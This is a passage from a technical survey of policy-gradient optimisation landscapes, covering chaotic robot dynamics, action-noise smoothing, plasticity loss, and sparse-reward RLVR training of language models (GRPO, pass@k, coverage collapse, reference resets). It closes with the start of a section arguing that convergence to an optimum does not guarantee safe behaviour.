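The tail penalty cuts the spread by 75 per cent on Walker2D but raises it by 56 per cent on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues attribute this exception to the critic. On HalfCheetah, variation in the critic's values correlated fairly well with variation in returns (0.74), so plain PPO was already adequate. On Walker2D the correlation was only 0.20. Four robots are too few to establish this explanation.

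The training method also affects how far the parameters can move before performance collapses. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares PPO with evolution strategies. One of its measures is the size of random parameter change at which half of 64 perturbed copies no longer solve the task. Depending on the measure, policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did. This is consistent with how evolution strategies train, which is by perturbing the parameters and optimising average performance under that noise. However, the tasks were small control problems and grid worlds, not robots.

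### Chaotic dynamics and missing gradients

Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, propose a deeper cause of roughness. They consider a deterministic policy, a discounted cost over an infinite horizon, and a state that stays within a bounded region. If two runs of a chaotic system start a tiny distance δ apart, the distance between them grows roughly like δe^(λt), where λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. With λ = 0.1, it grows by about 10.5 per cent per step. A small change in the policy's parameters separates the runs in the same way.

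The growth ends when the separation is as large as the region allows, after about

T = ln(1/δ)/λ

steps. From then on, the two runs can have unrelated costs. Discounting gives those later costs a total weight proportional to γ^T, and substituting T gives

γ^T = δ^α, with α = −ln γ / λ.

The cost differences before time T add up to the same order. Hence, if λ is greater than −ln γ,

|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C‖θ′ − θ‖^α

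for some constant C and all θ′ near θ. Mathematicians call this Hölder continuity with exponent α. A function with a finite slope at θ satisfies the inequality with exponent 1. With α below 1, the bound allows the ratio of the change in cost to the change in parameters to grow without limit as the change shrinks, in which case there is no gradient to estimate.

For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, −ln γ is 0.01005 and α is about 0.1. Halving the bound on the change in cost then requires a change in parameters about 1,000 times smaller. With γ = 0.9, −ln γ is 0.105, which exceeds λ. Discounting then shrinks future costs faster than trajectories diverge, and the change in cost is at most proportional to the change in parameters.

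This theorem only limits how rough the landscape can be, although Wang and colleagues call it a non-smoothness result. They acknowledge that a constant cost satisfies its assumptions and gives a flat landscape. They also show by example that no better exponent holds in general. Chaotic dynamics can therefore remove the gradient, but they don't always do so.

In a variant of their examples, the total cost has no finite slope at b = 0, where b is the constant term in the policy a = 1.105s + b. The state s lies between −1 and 1, the next state is the action a clipped to that range, and the cost per step is |s|. The start state is 0 and the discount factor γ is 0.99. With b = 0, the state never moves and the total cost is 0. With b = 10⁻⁶, the state drifts away from 0, reaches 1 after 116 steps and stays there, for a total cost of about 35. With b = 10⁻¹², the total cost is still about 9.

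This system is unstable but not chaotic, so the effect does not require chaos. It requires λ to exceed −ln γ, and here λ is about 0.1 and −ln γ is about 0.01. A gain of 0.5 instead of 1.105 would remove the effect. The limits on the state keep the cost finite, so this system lacks the barrier that keeps gradient descent on LQR away from unstable gains.

Wang and colleagues use the logistic map, sₜ₊₁ = θsₜ(1 − sₜ), as a chaotic example, with θ as the policy parameter. They plot the cost for θ between 3.3 and 3.9. The cost curve becomes rougher as γ rises, and for large γ it fluctuates violently even within a very small interval. They say chaos starts at θ = 3.3, but the usual value is about 3.57, so the lower part of the plotted range is not chaotic.

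They also estimate the exponent from samples. The program adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the parameters and computes the variance of the cost. For small σ the variance grows like σ^(2α), so on logarithmic axes a slope of 2 indicates a smooth function and a smaller slope indicates roughness. At randomly chosen network parameters and γ = 0.9, they found:

- a slope of 1.98 for a single pendulum, which is not chaotic
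- an exponent of about 0.43 for the acrobot, a chaotic double pendulum
- a slope far below 2 for the hopper

If the formula for α is exact for the acrobot, then λ is about 0.24, and the exponent at γ = 0.99 would be only 0.04. Plots of the cost along the estimated gradient support the trend. For the hopper, the curve was nearly straight at γ = 0.8 and completely irregular at γ = 0.99.

These plots sum only the first 1,000 steps. Wang and colleagues point out that over a finite horizon the cost is smooth if the dynamics are differentiable. A gradient then exists, but it may be useless. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, a parameter's effect on the discounted cost can grow by a factor of about 10³⁹ in 1,000 steps, so the gradient would predict the cost only for extremely small changes in the parameter. Many programs also end a run when the robot falls, and *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel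 Differentiable Simulation* (2022) notes that this adds discontinuities.

The networks in these tests were also untrained, and a good controller usually makes the motion more stable. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) compares policy networks with trajectory optimisation, which chooses every motor torque in advance. For hopping, running and walking robots, the trajectory landscapes had more local optima or noise for longer motions, while the policy landscapes around trained networks had almost spherical peaks. Feedback probably explains the difference, because a policy can correct small deviations that would grow under a fixed sequence of torques. Rahn and colleagues' results show that this correction can still fail for some trained policies.

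### How random actions smooth the landscape

Policy gradient methods usually train a random policy, even if engineers later switch the randomness off. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) shows that this randomness smooths the optimisation landscape. If Q(a) is the return after action a in a fixed state, and actions have a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the expected return is the average of Q(μ + σz) over standard normal z. This average is a smooth function of μ even when Q is jagged. The REINFORCE formula estimates its slope without differentiating Q, so it works even where the deterministic policy has no gradient.

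The noise reduces fine detail in Q more than broad features, because it multiplies a ripple sin(ka) by exp(−k²σ²/2). For k = 100, σ = 0.05 reduces the ripple to four millionths of its height, while σ = 0.005 leaves 88 per cent of it.

The smoothing also explains why published slices can look different. Ilyas et al. averaged many runs of a policy with random actions and found a fairly smooth surface. Wang et al. and Rahn et al. turned off the randomness for evaluation and found rough surfaces. The two kinds of plot show different functions, so both can be correct.

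Smoothing can also remove a good policy. A spike in Q of the form exp(−a²/(2w²)) has height 1 at its centre, but averaging over Gaussian action noise with standard deviation σ reduces this to w/√(w² + σ²). With w = 0.005 and σ = 0.05, about a tenth of the height remains, or about a hundredth if the spike is equally narrow in two action dimensions. In the example with gain 1.105, adding action noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ raises the cost at b = 0 from 0 to about 28.

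Reducing σ during training brings the smoothed return closer to the original but also restores the roughness. Wang and colleagues describe this using the heat equation, which models how heat spreads out and sharp features disappear. The smoothed return obeys this equation with σ² as time, so reducing σ runs it backwards, and tiny errors can then grow without limit.

They also prove that, for a fixed state and a fixed function Q, no policy with σ > 0 is a strict local maximum if σ is adjustable. This does not guarantee a good policy, because improvements in different states can conflict.

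A simulated hopper had to learn to stand under four noise levels (σ), with five seeds for each. Training was stable with σ = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, but not with 0.005 or 5. With σ = 0.05 the hopper learned to stand, and the deterministic landscape was rough around the initial policy but smooth around the final one. The best noise level depends on the task. In *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018), all noise levels tested on HalfCheetah led to similar final rewards.

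A simplified quadrotor gave the opposite result. Its two propellers must push almost equally or it flips. When Wang and colleagues started training at the optimal controller, performance dropped after one epoch and never recovered. They conclude that smoothing had removed a narrow peak. Too large an update could cause the same initial drop, so comparing several step sizes would make the conclusion more convincing.

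### Shrinking noise and loss of plasticity

Plasticity is a network's ability to learn something new after earlier training. Researchers have blamed its loss on inactive units, large weights and sharp curvature, among other causes. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) links the loss to the action noise in PPO, which tends to shrink during training.

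For an action a = μ(s) + σξ, the derivative of log π with respect to the network's parameters is the derivative of μ times ξ/σ. Sampled gradients therefore grow like 1/σ, and the curvature of the sampled surrogate grows like 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the curvature can rise a hundredfold and the longest stable step of plain gradient ascent can shrink by the same factor. The exact return may still be smooth, because averaging over the noise can cancel the factors of 1/σ.

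To check the scaling, Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with 30 random seeds and reset σ every 500 iterations. The gradient length scaled as a power of σ with an exponent slightly beyond −1, and the curvature scaled with an exponent of about −2.

They then reran a benchmark that Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues had made popular by 2024, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks while the ground's friction changes every 2 million steps. Across 100 seeds, ordinary PPO eventually collapsed, and σ shrank at the same time. Penalising large weights prevented the collapse and kept σ larger.

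When Grieco and colleagues reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ², PPO no longer collapsed, but its reward levelled off just above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. In a separate experiment, they set σ throughout training to the values it had taken under the weight penalty, and ordinary PPO did about as well as the penalised version. Sharp curvature therefore seems to explain the collapse, but adapting to new ground also requires enough exploration.

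Continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting little-used units, had come out ahead in the earlier benchmark, which compared policies with different levels of action noise. When Grieco and colleagues compared the final policies with action noise switched off, continual backpropagation scored 20 per cent lower than the weight penalty alone.

They conclude that σ alone can fully explain why many remedies work. This goes too far, because they matched the noise path of only one remedy on one benchmark. Other researchers have studied plasticity loss in PPO with discrete actions, where there is no σ to shrink.

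### Why training works on robots anyway

PPO has trained walking robots and robot arms that work outside the simulator, despite cliffs, fragile policies and poor gradient estimates. Parallel simulation is one reason. In the arm experiments of Grieco and colleagues, 4,096 simulated robots collected 98,304 steps per iteration, and each gradient used a quarter of them, about 12 times the 2,000 state-action pairs common in 2018. If the samples are independent, a cosine similarity of 0.1 between the estimated and true gradients at the old batch size would rise to about 0.33. Parallel robots also start from many different states, which improves coverage of the state space. More samples give a better estimate of the smoothed landscape's gradient, although the deterministic landscape remains rough.

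Reward design changes the landscape itself. Grieco and colleagues scored the arm with a formula modelled on the training reward. For a distance x in metres between the hand and its target, the position terms are

−0.2x + 0.1(1 − tanh(x/0.1)).

Half a metre from the target, the second term has a slope of only about 0.0002, so it would create a plateau if used alone. The first term adds a constant slope of 0.2 that guides the hand towards the target. Close to the target, the second term's slope rises to 1, which rewards precision. Rewarding the hand only for reaching the target exactly would define a similar task but leave most policies on a plateau.

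Developers can also discard bad runs. If three in ten training runs produce a usable controller, ten runs have a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one. A successful robot is therefore weak evidence that its training was reliable. Choosing among runs by average return alone is not enough, because policies with equal returns can differ greatly in how easily they fail.

Grieco and colleagues locked one joint, continued training in simulation, and then tested one policy per method on a real arm. To avoid picking a favourable run, they chose the policy whose reward was the median of 30 seeds. Over 50 targets, the policy that had restarted with large action noise scored 0.045 on average, while the others scored about −0.01. The difference is statistically significant across targets, but with only one policy per method, the test does not measure variation between seeds on the real arm.

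Of the older findings, the wide spread of returns after one update has the clearest recent support. Jabs and colleagues found it again in 2026, although in the same simulator, Brax. Neither they nor Grieco and colleagues compared sampled gradients with nearly exact ones or estimated Hölder exponents for trained controllers, so the figures from 2018 and 2023 may not apply to training with thousands of parallel robots.

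## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for language models uses much the same clipped policy gradient methods as robotics. Text has no contact forces or chaotic dynamics to make the landscape rough, but rewards are often much rarer than in robotics. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the finished answer, for example by comparing it with a known result or running tests on code. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, though the check may not capture what the developers want.

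### Text as a sequence of actions

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Melo, Abate and Gal, 2025) treats this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to form the new state. The policy is a softmax over the network's scores for all the tokens in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000. When an agent runs code or calls other software, the output also becomes part of its next state.

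If only the finished answer earns a reward, one can also treat the whole answer as a single action. Each prompt is then a one-step problem with a very large number of actions. Unlike actions in a tabular policy, these answers share parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others.

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a widely used method for this problem. For each prompt it samples a group of G answers with rewards R₁, …, R_G, and gives every token of answer i the advantage

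Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + a small constant).

These advantages go into PPO's clipped objective, with the group's average reward replacing the critic. The objective usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the base model, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved during training. If one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it receives an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong answer receives about −0.26. If half are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1.

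### When every answer in the group fails

If all the answers in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero. With success probability p, a group of 16 contains no correct answer with probability (1 − p)¹⁶. For p = 0.0001 this is 99.8 per cent, so only about one group in 625 gives any gradient from the reward. It takes about 6,900 answers to have an even chance of seeing at least one success. At p = 0.99, about 85 per cent of groups are entirely correct and also give no gradient, but this is harmless because little remains to learn.

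Larger groups would reduce the sampling problem, but the exact gradient is tiny too. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, consider rewards between −1 and 1. Let V be the average reward for one prompt and σ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's answers. They prove that

‖∇V‖ ≤ 6LΓσ^(2/3),

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and Γ bounds how strongly the parameters affect the scores. If nearly all answers earn the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even if that reward is poor.

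With V as the baseline, the policy gradient formula explains why:

∇V = E[(r − V) ∇log π(y | x)],

where y is the answer and x the prompt. Each token adds at most √2 Γ to the length of ∇log π, which gives ‖∇V‖ ≤ √2 LΓ E|r − V|. This version is tighter. At p = 0.0001, σ^(2/3) is about 0.046, while E|r − V| is about 0.0002, so the general theorem allows a gradient about 1,000 times longer than the largest one possible.

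GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes little here, because it multiplies the update from a group with a single success by about four but doesn't make such groups any more common. Adaptive optimisers don't help either, because they rescale the gradient of a whole batch, and a prompt with a vanishing gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others. Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem by maximising log π(y | x) for a given correct answer y. Its gradient is ∇π/π, and dividing by π cancels the small factor of π in ∇π.

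Razin and colleagues tested this on seven text-generation datasets with GPT-2 and T5-base, two small models from around 2019. Three datasets contained many prompts with low average reward and almost no variation in reward, and reinforcement learning barely improved the reward on them. Raising the learning rate, changing the softmax temperature and adding entropy regularisation did not solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised fine-tuning worked better. On some datasets, fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the prompts was enough for later reinforcement learning to reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after fine-tuning on all of them.

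### Multiplying elements in sequence

Low reward variance is enough to cause a plateau, but plateaus also occur without it. *RLVR Landscapes for Iterated Multiplications Can Be Benign* (Rubin and Ringel, 2026) studies a task in which random guessing succeeds fairly often at any length, but the reward gives almost no information about the intermediate steps.

The input is a sequence x₁, …, x_T of symbols from an alphabet of size q. A multiplication table B combines two symbols into one, and every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. This structure is called a quasigroup, and it is a group if the multiplication is associative. The running product is s₁ = x₁ and sₜ = B[sₜ₋₁, xₜ]. The policy writes one token yₜ per input symbol and receives a reward of 1 if the last token equals s_T. The earlier tokens earn no direct reward. With q = 2 and addition modulo 2, the task is to compute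 the parity of a bit string.

In the basic version, the policy is a table indexed by the current input, the policy's previous token and the step number. The policy cannot look back at earlier inputs, so it must use its tokens as memory. As with the memory of an LQG controller, the labels are arbitrary, and any consistent renaming of the intermediate tokens gives the same reward. Each solution therefore has (q!)^(T−1) equivalent versions, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ for q = 5 symbols and T = 8 steps.

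Rubin and Ringel call a policy untied if it has separate table entries for each step. A run then uses each entry at most once, so the return J is linear in the probabilities of any one entry while the others stay fixed. If a policy is a local maximum and chooses randomly between two tokens somewhere, both tokens must be equally good there, so all their probability can move to one of them without changing J. Every local maximum is therefore connected to a deterministic policy by a path along which J is constant.

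This leads to a map from RLVR to a spin glass, a physical model of many interacting spins whose energy often has a great many local minima. Each table entry is a spin, the token stored there is its direction, and the energy of a deterministic policy σ is −J(σ). The coefficient τ of the entropy bonus corresponds to temperature. With Z = Σ exp(J(σ)/τ), summed over all deterministic policies, every untied policy π satisfies

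J(π) + τ × (sum of the entropies of its entries) ≤ τ ln Z.

For parity, Rubin and Ringel calculate Z exactly. At low temperature, perfect policies dominate the sum. At high temperature, policies that do no better than chance dominate because they are far more numerous. With ten input bits, only 512 of the 2³⁸ deterministic policies are perfect. The switch is abrupt for long inputs and occurs near τ = 1/(6T ln 2), or about 0.024 for T = 10. Too much entropy regularisation can therefore make the best regularised policy useless for the task.

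### A way out of every trap, but a flat one

The main theorem concerns untied policies with the basic inputs and uniformly random sequences. From any deterministic policy, some series of single-entry changes leads to a perfect one without ever lowering the reward. The proof repairs collisions, which occur when two histories with different running products produce the same token, so that later steps cannot tell them apart:

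1. Find the earliest step with a collision. Before it, tokens and running products correspond one to one. Change the entries at this step so that each running product leads to whichever token currently earns the most.
2. If two products still share a token, another token must be unused, because there are q of each. No run reaches the next-step entries that would read the unused token, so rewriting them costs nothing. Give them the best continuation for one of the two products, then send that product to the unused token.
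3. Repeat for later steps. Once no collisions remain, correct the wrong answers at the last step.

Rubin and Ringel conclude that the reward has no suboptimal local maxima. Their theorem rules out traps that can be left only by losing reward, but it allows suboptimal policies that no small change improves. For example, in addition modulo 3 with two inputs, suppose that x₁ = 2 has its own token and always leads to the right answer, while x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 share a token whose continuation is right two thirds of the time for 0 and one third of the time for 1. The reward is then 2/3. The third token is unused, and its continuation suits x₁ = 2. Shifting a little probability from x₁ = 0 or x₁ = 1 to this token lowers the reward, and changing its continuation has no effect while the token is unused.

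This policy is a spurious local optimum by the definition used so far. It lies on a plateau, and escaping it requires changing the unused continuation first. The gradient is exactly zero for entries that no run visits, so it cannot guide that change.

Rubin and Ringel compared two ways of optimising a policy. A Monte Carlo search changes one entry of a deterministic policy at a time and accepts every change that does not lower the reward. Exact local updates move each entry of a stochastic policy part of the way to its best regularised value given the other entries, and are computed over all inputs, so they have no sampling error. All runs used untied policies, and the table gives the number that ended at a reward of exactly 1.

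| Task | Monte Carlo | Exact local updates | Local updates with random resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, 10 inputs | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Addition modulo 5, 8 inputs | 60 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
| Five-symbol quasigroup, 8 inputs | 60 of 60 | 23 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| The same, 3 to 6 inputs, wider view of the input (three variants) | 36 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| The same, 7 inputs, policy also reads the next three | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

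Monte Carlo search drifts across flat regions because it accepts neutral changes. The local updates instead spread probability evenly over equally good tokens and then stay there. Redrawing 2 per cent of the entries at random every ten rounds restores the drift and solves nearly every case. In the last row, this raises the average reward from 0.76 to 0.94, but no run produces a perfect policy. A larger entropy coefficient produces perfect policies in most runs of the three variants with a wider view, and makes little or no difference elsewhere.

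Genuine traps return when the policy uses the same table at every step, as a network with shared weights does. A token that is unused at one step may be in use at another, so the proof can no longer rely on preparatory changes that don't lower the reward. In the seven-input task, all 12 Monte Carlo runs with a shared table stopped at rewards between 0.83 and 0.98. For ten of them, Rubin and Ringel searched the whole surrounding plateau and found no path to higher reward.

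Correlated inputs also create traps. Rubin and Ringel checked all 1.1 billion deterministic policies for parity at length 8, with each bit repeating the previous one 90 per cent of the time. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the 35 million local maxima were traps, but about one in eight Monte Carlo runs ended in a trap. The traps are policies that ignore one or two of the inputs and still score 0.90 or 0.82.

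### What the transformer runs needed

Rubin and Ringel then trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on the same tasks from random initial weights. It had one layer and 791,000 parameters. Success depended on an unusually large entropy bonus and a curriculum that began with sequences of length 1 and moved to longer ones each time accuracy passed 90 per cent.

With an entropy coefficient of 0.1 or less, every run was at chance on sequences of length 8. At 0.3, five of eight runs on addition modulo 5 and three of eight on the quasigroup exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, and some continued to lengths of 18 or 20. The parity runs stayed at chance. At 1, all five runs on addition modulo 5 and two of five on parity succeeded, but the quasigroup runs collapsed. These coefficients are 10 to 100 times larger than usual.

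To test whether the tabular theorem applies to transformers, Rubin and Ringel trained networks to copy successive policies along Monte Carlo escape paths, and interpolated between their weights. The reward fell on only 21 of 180 steps, and by at most 0.002. So a transformer can follow such a path when supervised training guides it, but the need for strong regularisation suggests that policy gradients often don't find one. Rubin and Ringel also warn that entropy bonuses this large would probably damage a pretrained model.

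### New solutions or old ones made likelier

Developers normally start RLVR from a base model already trained on large amounts of text. RLVR might find solutions that the base model lacks, or it might only make existing ones more probable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, code and questions about images. The mathematics models were Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion.

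The models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than the base models when each had one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models caught up and overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. During training, the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

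To check whether lucky guesses explained the successes at large k, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model gave at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Guessing is also unlikely to explain code that passes every test.

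Pass@256 can fall even when the model can still solve every problem. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.001. Average pass@1 then rises from 2 to 48 per cent, while average pass@256 falls from 99 to 61 per cent, because the trained model needs about 20 times as many attempts on average to solve the second problem. Conversely, a softmax policy gives every possible answer some positive probability, so the base model could in principle produce any answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would succeed with enough samples. The practical dispute is therefore about whether training can raise probabilities that are too small to show up in any feasible number of samples.

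*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a base model can solve. The method uses pass@k to find problems near or beyond the base model's limit, adds guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rise for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. But Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, extends what the student can solve. The new solutions may therefore come from the teacher, with reinforcement learning only making them reliable.

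*MInTRL* (2026) also starts from the premise that, when samples are limited, training treats correct answers too rare to be sampled as if they had no reward. It therefore inserts a few corrections into the model's own answers. Each correction can bring in answers that are less likely by up to a fixed factor, so the maximum combined factor grows exponentially with the number of corrections. The model may not be able to learn reliably from corrected answers that are too unlikely under its current policy.

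By contrast, Rubin and Ringel's transformer had no pretraining and no teacher, yet it learned a procedure for sequences of 18 or more symbols from a reward on the last token alone. However, the curriculum made this much easier. A policy that has mastered one length only has to learn one more multiplication for the next, and it guesses the right symbol a fifth of the time. The result shows that RLVR can build a new skill in small steps when someone supplies suitable intermediate tasks, at least for a tiny network and a simple algorithmic task.

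### The base-model barrier

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) addresses the dispute with a theorem about a simplified language model. The features are fixed, as if only the last layer were trained, and each prompt has a single correct answer of N tokens, with k options per token. Under a margin assumption, some setting of the weights scores the correct next token at least γ above every alternative whenever the preceding answer tokens are correct.

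Suppose the model that generates the training answers produces the correct answer to a prompt with probability at least α. A policy gradient method then reaches an expected error of ε on such prompts after about 1/(αγ²ε) updates, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is feasible if α is 0.01, since 1/α is then 100. But if the model chooses each of an answer's N tokens uniformly from k options, α is k^(−N), so for k = 5 and N = 20 the factor 1/α is about 10¹⁴.

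Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of reward checks exponential in N to get well below the base model's overall error. The difficulty depends on how the base model's success probability varies across prompts. A large group of prompts with near-zero success probability limits how far the error can fall, even if training perfects all the others. In their simulations, the average success probability on such prompts stayed at zero throughout training.

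Rewards for intermediate steps prevent the number of guesses from growing exponentially. If a checker confirms each token before the model writes the next, the model needs about k guesses per token, or about 100 in total for k = 5 and N = 20. In the theorem, the number of checks grows linearly with N and, in the worst case, linearly with k. Rubin and Ringel's curriculum had a similar effect by rewarding short products first.

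The lower bound is a worst-case result, so real mathematics problems may be easier. Many have several correct solutions, and practice on easier problems may teach methods that carry over to harder ones. The theorem also assumes fixed features, so it does not account for training that improves the network's internal representation. Still, it explains why checking only final answers can fail on long tasks, even when the policy class contains a perfect solution and the optimiser is as good as possible.

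### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Training can also lose solutions that the base model finds easily. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure coverage by the average number of samples needed to obtain an optimal answer:

C_π = E[1 / π(optimal answers | x)].

A low value of C means good coverage. One constructed problem has a single prompt, a tabular softmax policy and a base model with C of at most 6, so an optimal answer turns up at least once in six samples on average. Plain policy gradient with exact gradients first raises C to exp(Θ(1/√ε)), where ε is the target gap to the best reward, even though the reward keeps improving. The number of steps needed to recover is at least proportional to the highest value C reaches.

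The mechanism resembles the earlier softmax example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, where the second-best action at first takes probability from the best. Huang and colleagues show that the effect can be exponentially bad even when training starts from a base model that already answers well. Their result concerns a specially built problem, but Yue and colleagues' pass@k curves fit the same pattern of rising reward and shrinking coverage. Sampling noise and shared parameters could also produce this pattern, so the match does not establish the cause.

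The theorem still applies when the objective includes a KL penalty towards the base model, whatever the penalty's strength. The penalty's weight must be of order ε for the policy to come within ε of the best reward, and a penalty that weak does little to prevent the loss of a good answer. If an answer's probability falls from 1/6 to one in a million, the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability is −12, so a penalty with weight 0.01 adds only 0.12 to the answer's effective reward.

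Huang and colleagues propose to keep the penalty strong and move its reference point. After each round of training, the current policy becomes the new reference. If a round solves its regularised problem exactly, the result is

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(η r(y)),

where 1/η is the weight of the penalty. The best answer's probability can never fall in such a round. For answers with rewards of 1 and 0.9 and η = 1, the odds in favour of the better one grow by 10.5 per cent per round, so going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes 46 rounds. Reaching the same odds with a fixed reference would require a penalty weight of about 0.02 from the start, weak enough to let the policy wander far from the base model on the way.

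For softmax policies over fixed features, Huang and colleagues prove that variants of PPO and GRPO with such resets reach near-optimal policies. The number of samples and gradient steps they need depends on the base model's coverage. The guarantee also covers simplified versions of the methods behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models. The result is consistent with the base-model barrier, because resets only preserve good answers that the base model already gives with reasonable probability. If that probability is close to zero, learning still takes an enormous number of samples and gradient steps.

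### Changing the objective or the step

Entropy control is another way to preserve alternatives. If an update changes the score of token a by δ(a), the entropy of the policy changes to first order by

−Cov(log π(a), δ(a)),

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. Entropy therefore falls whenever training raises the scores of tokens that are already likely. Ganqu Cui and colleagues analysed this mechanism in 2025 and reported that entropy often collapses early in RLVR, after which the reward stops improving. They proposed to limit updates on the small share of tokens that contribute most to the covariance.

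Slowing the decline in entropy keeps alternatives available for sampling but does not identify which is right. The evidence for plain entropy bonuses is therefore mixed, as they were essential for Rubin and Ringel's small transformer but inadequate in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu et al., 2026) found that entropy bonuses did not help in a maze task either. Its agents earn 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate reward c for a safe fallback, such as admitting they don't know the answer. If an agent's average reward is below c, the policy gradient makes the fallback more likely. Once the agent almost always falls back, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability of doing anything else. With c = 0.4, a maze policy of 4 million parameters trained with GRPO began to fall back every time after only a few updates.

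Their alternative maximises

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E),

where p_S and p_E are the probabilities of success and error. The logarithms divide each gradient by the corresponding probability, so the exact gradient does not vanish when the policy always falls back. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1 to 8.9 per cent and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The language models in these experiments had 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

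The estimate from samples is less robust than the exact gradient, because a group without a success contains no information about how to succeed. When successes are much rarer than one per group, the expected update towards success is again proportional to p_S, as with the plain gradient. The logarithm therefore helps most once the number of samples per group approaches 1/p_S, which is consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that larger groups work better.

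Other remedies concern the length and direction of the step. Because single updates can ruin a policy, developers usually choose very small learning rates and thousands of answers per update. Melo and colleagues instead estimate how far a proposed step Δ would change the return and the policy:

change in J ≈ ∇J·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ, KL divergence ≈ ½ΔᵀFΔ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J and F is the Fisher information matrix. These matrices are far too large to compute for a whole language model, so the method models only the last layer and evaluates the curvature only along the step. It then leaves out the tokens that contribute most to abrupt changes, typically fewer than 8 per cent.

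On mathematics benchmarks, the method allowed more aggressive updates, which made GRPO collapse, and needed up to 30 times fewer samples than GRPO with its usual cautious settings. It makes better use of existing gradients, but a group of answers that are all wrong still produces no gradient. The method also ignores curvature due to the earlier layers.

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) traces some of the instability to the shape of PPO's loss. For a token with a negative advantage, the loss is proportional to the token's probability, which is an S-shaped function of its score. The gradient is small when the token is very likely, grows as its probability falls towards one half, and then shrinks again. Steps can therefore get larger while training seems to be making progress.

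The proposed alternative computes a target score for each token,

z* = z_old + A/β,

where A is the advantage and β the strength of the KL penalty, and fits the network to the targets by squared error or a similar loss. This loss is convex in the scores. The softmax of the target scores is proportional to π_old exp(A/β), the same form as an exact round with a reference reset, so the two proposals are closely related.

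The loss is convex in the scores, but not necessarily in the network's weights. The paper's proof that the gradient points towards nearby good weights assumes that the scores change almost linearly with the weights over that distance. This is plausible for small steps in a very large network, but the proof does not cover distant solutions. In the main experiments, a second, already tuned language model supplies the advantages of all tokens, so the experiments test stability with plentiful feedback rather than learning from rare successes. If only correct answers are rewarded and every answer in a group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the target scores equal the old ones.

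## Wrong rewards and untrained states: unsafe behaviour at an optimum

A proof that training converges to the best policy can look like a guarantee of safe behaviour. The argument from convergence to safety needs three premises:

1. Training reaches the optimum, or comes close to it.
2. The optimum of the stated reward is the behaviour that the designers intended.
3. Good performance in the training states determines what the policy does in other states.

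Landscape results support only the first premise. They prove it for LQR with exact gradients, but plain softmax policies can need impractically many steps, and no such proof exists for networks of ordinary size. Even a near-optimal policy may be unsafe, because the theorems bound only the gap in average return. If an episode earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, a policy that fails in one episode in a hundred is within 0.01 of the best possible return, whether its failures are harmless stops or serious accidents.

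### Optimising the wrong reward

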